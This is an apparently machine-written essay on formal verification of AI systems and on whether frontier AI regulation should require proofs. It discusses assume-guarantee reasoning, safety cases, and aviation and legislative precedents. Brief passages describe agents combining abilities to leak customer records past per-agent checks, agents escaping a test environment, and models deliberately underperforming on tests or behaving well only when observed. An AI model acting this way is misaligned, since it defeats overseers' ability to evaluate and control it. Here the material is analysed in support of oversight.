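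The rest depends on what happens after the checker blocks an action. On the island with the battery, the checker could always order the generator to start, which was both safe and useful. When the checker blocks a refund, a customer-service agent can safely stop, but the customer still has no refund. To finish the task, the agent needs a different plan that obeys the rule, and the checker doesn't supply one. The agent might do much better if each block came with a reason, or if the model were trained to replan after a block.

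These findings all need more evidence. The 5% figure comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main findings the lowest grade for certainty. They expect further studies to produce substantially different numbers, and the direction of the result is easier to believe than its size.

### When proofs about parts add up

A company's system contains many parts, and nobody wants to prove everything about all of them at once. Assume-guarantee reasoning lets engineers verify each part separately. They write

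⟨*A*⟩ *M* ⟨*G*⟩

to mean that component *M* keeps guarantee *G* as long as its surroundings satisfy assumption *A*. Suppose the approval service guarantees, with no assumptions, that only managers can create approvals. Suppose the payment checker assumes exactly this, and guarantees that no large payment goes out without a manager's approval. Then the two together have the checker's guarantee, and its assumption has disappeared because the other part supplies it.

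Leip's theorem has an unproven assumption of this kind, that nothing outside the process interferes with it. A verified kernel could guarantee this. But the theorem is about programs on Linux, and seL4 is a different and far smaller kernel, so the two proofs can't be combined.

Sometimes the guarantees for two parts depend on each other. For example, a ledger is accurate if the checker reports every payment, and the checker stays within budget if the ledger is accurate. This circular reasoning is sound when each guarantee at one moment relies only on the other at earlier moments, because the proof can then go forward one step at a time from a correct start. It isn't sound for guarantees that something will eventually happen. If one agent promises to pay once it sees an approval, and another promises to approve once it sees a receipt, both can keep their promises even if the invoice is never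 paid.

Proofs that two agents are each safe don't guarantee that they are safe together if one proof relies on an unstated assumption. Suppose a company requires that no customer record leaves its network. One agent can read the records and write to a shared notes file, but can't send anything out. A second agent can read the notes and send email, but can't open the records. Each agent provably meets the requirement, but together they violate it if the first copies a record into the notes and the second emails the notes to a supplier. Both proofs are correct. The second agent is safe only while the notes contain no records, and nobody required the first agent to keep records out of them.

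Writing the assumption down reveals the gap but doesn't close it. The company could block exact copies of records from the notes, but a language model can paraphrase, and "contains no information from a customer record" is nearly as hard to formalise as "doesn't mislead". It is easy to prove that the second agent follows a cruder rule, such as writing only to addresses inside the company, but the rule makes the agent somewhat less useful. Even then, the rule keeps records inside the company only if email is the only way out. The AI agents that escaped from a test environment in July 2026 used a route that the operator had tested but had not proved closed.

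Checking agents in pairs doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose one agent can copy encrypted records, a second holds the key, and a third can send email. No pair can leak readable records, because the copier and the sender lack the key, the copier and the key-holder can't send anything, and the key-holder and the sender have no records. All three together can decrypt the records and email them out. A team of 20 agents has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If extra agents can only add abilities, one check of the whole team covers every smaller group, but the company has to repeat that check each time it gives any agent a new tool.

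## Should frontier AI be restricted to verifiable designs?

Engineers can now prove useful things about the software around a frontier model, but almost nothing about what the model will write or do. The effect of a law restricting frontier AI to verifiable designs would therefore depend heavily on its wording. One rule would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A stricter rule would forbid deploying a system without a proof. A weaker one would require the developer to document an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough.

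### Rudin's rule

Rudin suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should deploy a black box if an interpretable model exists with the same level of performance. Written out for a black box *B*, the rule is:

*If some interpretable model performs as well as B, do not deploy B.*

If no interpretable model matches *B*, the rule permits *B*, however opaque or dangerous it may be. Nobody has built an interpretable model that matches a frontier model, so the rule does not restrict frontier AI as a technology. Replacing "interpretable" with "verifiable" would not change this, because no verifiable model matches a frontier model either.

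Rudin's rule can still forbid particular uses of frontier AI, because it concerns decisions. If a parole board asked a chatbot to predict re-arrest, and a list of three rules predicted it as accurately as the chatbot, the board would have to use the list.

One weakness is that somebody has to look for the interpretable model, and the seller of a black box has no reason to. Rudin therefore also suggested a milder rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. The seller would still be building a competitor to its own product, and might not try very hard to make it accurate.

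*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), by Rudin and David Carlson, is stricter. It rules out black boxes for high-stakes decisions "unless absolutely necessary", and expresses doubt that they ever are. The critic no longer has to produce an equally good model, because the user has to show a need for the black box. A chatbot that gives medical advice is allowed by default under the first wording, but under the second its developer would have to show that the advice is necessary. That might be easy in a region without doctors and hard in a city with many.

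### No deployment without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro came close to proposing the strict rule when they called provably safe systems the only path to controllable AGI. ARIA's original plan for gatekeepers was similar but easier to satisfy, since the network could stay opaque.

Either version has to name the property to be proved. If a statute asked only for "a proof of safety", a developer could satisfy it by proving that its chatbot never writes more than 4,000 tokens in one answer, which follows from a counter in the software. The regulator would therefore have to publish a list of specifications, and nobody knows how to write "harmless" as a specification. A list limited to what people can state today would leave out most of what they fear from a chatbot, and no frontier model would qualify if the list also included the rest.

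### A safety case

The weaker rule has a longer history. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues adapted the idea to frontier AI in 2024, and the UK's AI Security Institute set out a research agenda for it the same year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies.

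Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the usual format, which separates claims, arguments and evidence. For example:

- Claim: the model can't help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack.
- Evidence: the model failed a set of hacking tasks.
- Argument: a real attack is at least as hard as those tasks, and the testers drew out the model's full ability.

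The argument linking the test results to the claim is the part most likely to be wrong. If the model deliberately did badly on the tests, or if someone later gives it better tools, the results are still accurate but no longer support the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for leaving out this argument and attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack.

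A proof can serve as evidence in a safety case. Lee and colleagues list formal methods as one of seven families of evidence, alongside tests, expert judgement and data from use. A company could support one claim with a proof about its payment checker and another with the results of attacks on the model.

They also explain why safety cases fit AI less well than they fit reactors. A classical safety case assumes a precise specification and components that behave predictably, but developers discover what a large model can do only after training it. And if a government department builds a service on another company's model, the supplier may update the model without notice, in which case the safety case no longer describes the system in use.

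Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" from safety engineering without much of the method. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and firing birds at it is only one of the later checks. Developers of frontier AI mostly start their safety cases once the model is finished, and these amount to a report that testers found nothing wrong. The result can be what safety engineers call paper safety, a document that approves a decision somebody has already made.

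Who judges a safety case, and how much risk they accept, determines what it blocks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a defined limit on risk, an outsider can hardly say that a safety case has failed.

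The rules give quite different verdicts on systems from earlier sections.

| System | Rudin's rule | Proof required | What a safety case would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, which predicts re-arrest | blocks it, because three simple rules are about as accurate | blocks it until its maker proves the listed properties | evidence on its errors for different groups |
| Standard network that grades arthritis from X-rays | blocks it, if a concept bottleneck model counts as interpretable | blocks it, because nobody can define a bone spur in pixels | clinical results, and a doctor's review |
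| Island power controller behind a checker | permits it, unless an interpretable controller saves as much fuel | permits it | evidence for the limit on demand and the accuracy of the meter |
| Frontier chatbot | permits it | blocks it | evidence about misuse, loss of control and the safeguards against both |

### When is a less accurate model worth having?

Where the verifiable model is less accurate, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a proof. Suppose a company operates the floodgates on a river and can choose between an accurate unverified model, a less accurate verified one, and paying staff to decide when to open the gates. The figures in this example are invented.

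Ordinary mistakes, such as flooding a field by opening a gate too early, cost €2 million a year with the unverified model and €5 million with the verified one. Staff cost €10 million a year, counting both their wages and their mistakes. The unverified model also has a probability *p* each year of causing a catastrophe that the staff would have avoided, at a cost of *C*. The proof rules out 80% of that risk. The remaining 20% comes from things the specification leaves out. The expected yearly losses, in millions of euros, are:

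unverified model = 2 + *pC*

verified model = 5 + 0.2*pC*

staff = 10

The unverified model is best when *pC* is below 3.75, and the verified model is best from 3.75 to 25. Above 25, the company should leave the decision to its staff.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Unverified model is best if *p* is | Verified model is best if *p* is | Staff are best if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | below 3.75% | 3.75% to 25% | above 25% |
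| €1 billion | below 0.375% | 0.375% to 2.5% | above 2.5% |
| €100 billion | below 0.00375% | 0.00375% to 0.025% | above 0.025% |

So a proof is worth €3 million a year of extra mistakes only when the stakes are in a middle range. When they are low, the proof costs more than it saves, and when they are very high, the 20% of the risk that it doesn't cover is still too much.

The middle range also depends on how much of the risk the proof rules out. If it rules out only 20%, the verified model's expected loss is 5 + 0.8*pC*, and it is never the best option. The company should use the unverified model when *pC* is below 8 and staff when it is above. With these costs, the verified model is worth considering only if the proof removes more than 62.5% of the risk. For frontier AI, the properties that engineers can currently prove about a large model remove very little of the risk that worries people.

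The calculation also assumes that somebody knows *p*. For a catastrophe costing €100 billion, the company would have to show that *p* is below 0.00375% before using the unverified model. By the earlier rule for failure-free tests, that would take about 80,000 simulated years without a catastrophe, in a simulator that models rare floods accurately. Two people who agree on every other number can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they guess differently about *p*, which neither can measure.

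### Who pays for errors and for delay

The company may not bear the whole loss. Suppose a catastrophe would cost €1 billion and *p* is 1%, but the company would go bankrupt after paying €50 million.

| Choice | Expected yearly loss to everyone | Expected yearly loss to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified model | €12 million | €2.5 million |
| Verified model | €7 million | €5.1 million |
| Staff | €10 million | €10 million |

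The verified model is best for society as a whole, but the company does better with the unverified one. The resulting losses fall on people affected by the model, who had no say in the choice. Stricter liability helps only up to the value of the company's assets and insurance. That is an argument for setting conditions before deployment when the possible harm is larger than any company could pay for.

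Delay also harms people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would profit from a lighter rule, but the argument holds regardless of who makes it. If frontier AI would bring forward a cure, a rule that delays the AI by two years will let people die whom the cure would have saved. Nobody will ever know who most of them were, whereas a regulator who approves a system that causes a disaster will have to explain that decision in public. Regulators therefore have reason to be too cautious, just as companies have reason to be too bold.

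Delay can also harm a single country. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed abroad if it legislated alone.

### The arguments over a strict rule

The case for requiring proof starts from harms that can't be undone. Aviation became safe partly by investigating crashes and changing the next aircraft. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI, such as an engineered pathogen or a loss of control over autonomous systems, might leave no chance to learn from the first accident. In the floodgate example, such harms have a very large *C*, so even a tiny *p* is too much.

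Supporters add that whoever creates the risk should have to show that it is acceptable. Society already expects this of drug and aircraft makers. The public can't inspect a model's weights or rerun the developer's tests, so critics who had to prove the risk unacceptable would usually fail for lack of access.

Neither of these arguments justifies requiring the developer to supply a proof instead of good test results. A better reason is that advanced models might behave well only during testing. Stelling and colleagues list this among the ways that AI differs from older hazards such as bridges, which don't change when they are inspected. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, more tests of the same kind add little evidence. A proof covers every input in the set, including those the model would treat as real use, so the model can't pass by behaving differently under observation.

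Opponents can accept all of this and still reject the rule, because no developer could prove a property that covers these harms for any current frontier model. Requiring such a proof would amount to a moratorium of unknown length, lasting until verification improves by several orders of magnitude and someone works out how to write the specification. A person who thinks *pC* is large enough may want that. But they should then argue for a moratorium and state its drawbacks, because calling it a design standard implies that compliant products exist.

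A second objection is that if one country demanded proofs, its users might turn to foreign models whose developers had done less testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report, notes that most leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. It adds that Chinese developers increasingly release their models' weights, which are then hard to control. This is a good objection to a strict rule in one country, but a weaker one to a rule that the main producers adopt together. It also counts to some degree against any costly safety requirement, including the tests that opponents of proof usually prefer.

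Verification could also create false confidence. A "formally verified" certificate might cover only a token limit or a small ball around one sentence, but customers would probably read it as a promise that the system is safe, and might then give the system jobs they would not have given an uncertified one. In the example, the company would believe that the proof removed 80% of the risk when it removed 20%, and would keep using the verified model in cases where it should have used staff.

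For now, these objections rule out requiring proofs about frontier models as a whole, but they are much weaker against requiring proofs about particular parts of a system. A regulator could ask for a proof that test environments have no route to the internet, or that an agent can't move money without approval. These requirements are short, the tools exist, and the cost of writing such proofs fell sharply in 2026. Such a rule would leave the model's own behaviour to tests and judgement, so the regulator would still have to decide which jobs to allow for a model whose behaviour is unproved.

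### What aviation asks of a neural network

Amodei has said governments should regulate AI the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory tests and audits and the power to block or reverse a release. Aviation is a useful precedent because its regulators have strict standards and have already had to decide how to handle neural networks.

European rules for large aeroplanes allow a failure that would cause a crash only if it is "extremely improbable", which in practice means less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. For software, regulators therefore look at how engineers developed it. In the most critical programs, engineers must trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of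 code back to a requirement. Since 2011, an industry standard called DO-333 has let manufacturers submit formal proofs in place of some tests, but it doesn't require them to.

This approach fails for a neural network, because no weight corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed a substitute called learning assurance, which it described in the 2024 second edition of its machine learning guidance. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It also assumes that the network stops learning before it goes into service.

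An applicant first describes the conditions in which the network will operate, such as the altitudes, weather and runway types for a landing aid. It must then show that the training data covers those conditions, that the network performs well on data not used in training, and that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output. Finally, it must show that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one the engineers trained. Formal methods are one way to meet some of these objectives, particularly the one about small changes. The guidance doesn't require a proof that the network is safe.

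In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a joint report on how far formal methods can help. Their main example was a convolutional network that estimates how many hours of life a mechanical bearing has left from a series of sensor measurements. EASA and Collins wrote two kinds of requirement for a verifier to check: sensor noise should change the estimate only slightly, and the estimated life must not go up if the signs of wear increase.

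The second requirement has the same form as the lender's rule that a higher income never lowers the score. Engineers could state it because the inputs are named physical quantities. So aviation uses proofs where engineers can state the requirement, and combines them with data checks and tests for everything else.

A frontier chatbot would have trouble with the first step, because users can type anything and no developer can show that the training data covers it all. Under EASA's approach, an applicant could try to narrow the job until its operating conditions can be described, for example to summarising maintenance logs for an engineer who checks the result. The precedent therefore gives considerable support to approving a model for one stated use at a time, but little to banning unprovable designs. Frontier developers, by contrast, release one model for nearly every purpose.

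### What frontier policy asks for now

The most restrictive prominent proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would stay in place until there is a broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper on provably safe systems, is the institute's president, but the statement doesn't mention proof. Its condition might be harder to meet than a demand for proof, because even if a verifier quickly settled a narrow theorem, scientists would still have to agree that it was the right theorem. They might also reach a consensus based on other evidence, without any proof.

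Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier and rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles:

- A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or use one internally.
- The government or licensed third parties test models, and can block both releases and training.
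- Outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.
- A company waits before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- A model that passes a capability threshold needs matching progress in safety and security before training or deployment continues.

None of these requires a proof. Amodei writes that risks can never fall to exactly zero but can become very small, which is the reasoning of a safety case. He would set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days to give people time to test and prepare. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. Parekh adds that the company has paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improve, so its decision to hold models back is based on test results.

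Another Anthropic proposal, described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. It includes a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies can't pick the most lenient one. This protection matters more for safety cases than for formal proofs, because a small program can check a proof regardless of who paid for it, while the verdict on a safety case depends on who judges it.

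The EU's AI Act, which is already law, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including documented attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A provider could meet all these duties through testing and risk management, without proving anything about the model. Stelling and colleagues explain that providers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which commits them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets certain criteria.

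California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish such frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. That gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to violate. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies write that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development.

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, contains the wording that sounds most like a demand for proof. The fifth of the ten gaps in British safeguards listed in its summary is the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". But the chapter on that gap is titled "Pre-release safety evidence", and nothing in the list refers to formal verification. When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asks for "independent verification of safety claims", it means that someone else should check them. The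 other gaps include the lack of powers to access models and halt their deployment, and the lack of any definition of acceptable risk. A regulator would need these powers and a definition before it could judge even a safety case.

The British government has not introduced the binding rules for powerful models that Labour promised in 2024, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The AI Security Institute tests new models, but the committee points out that the institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation and can't insist on seeing a model before release. The committee wants Parliament to change this. Less than three weeks after its report, Reynolds replied that the government opposes making even the tests compulsory.
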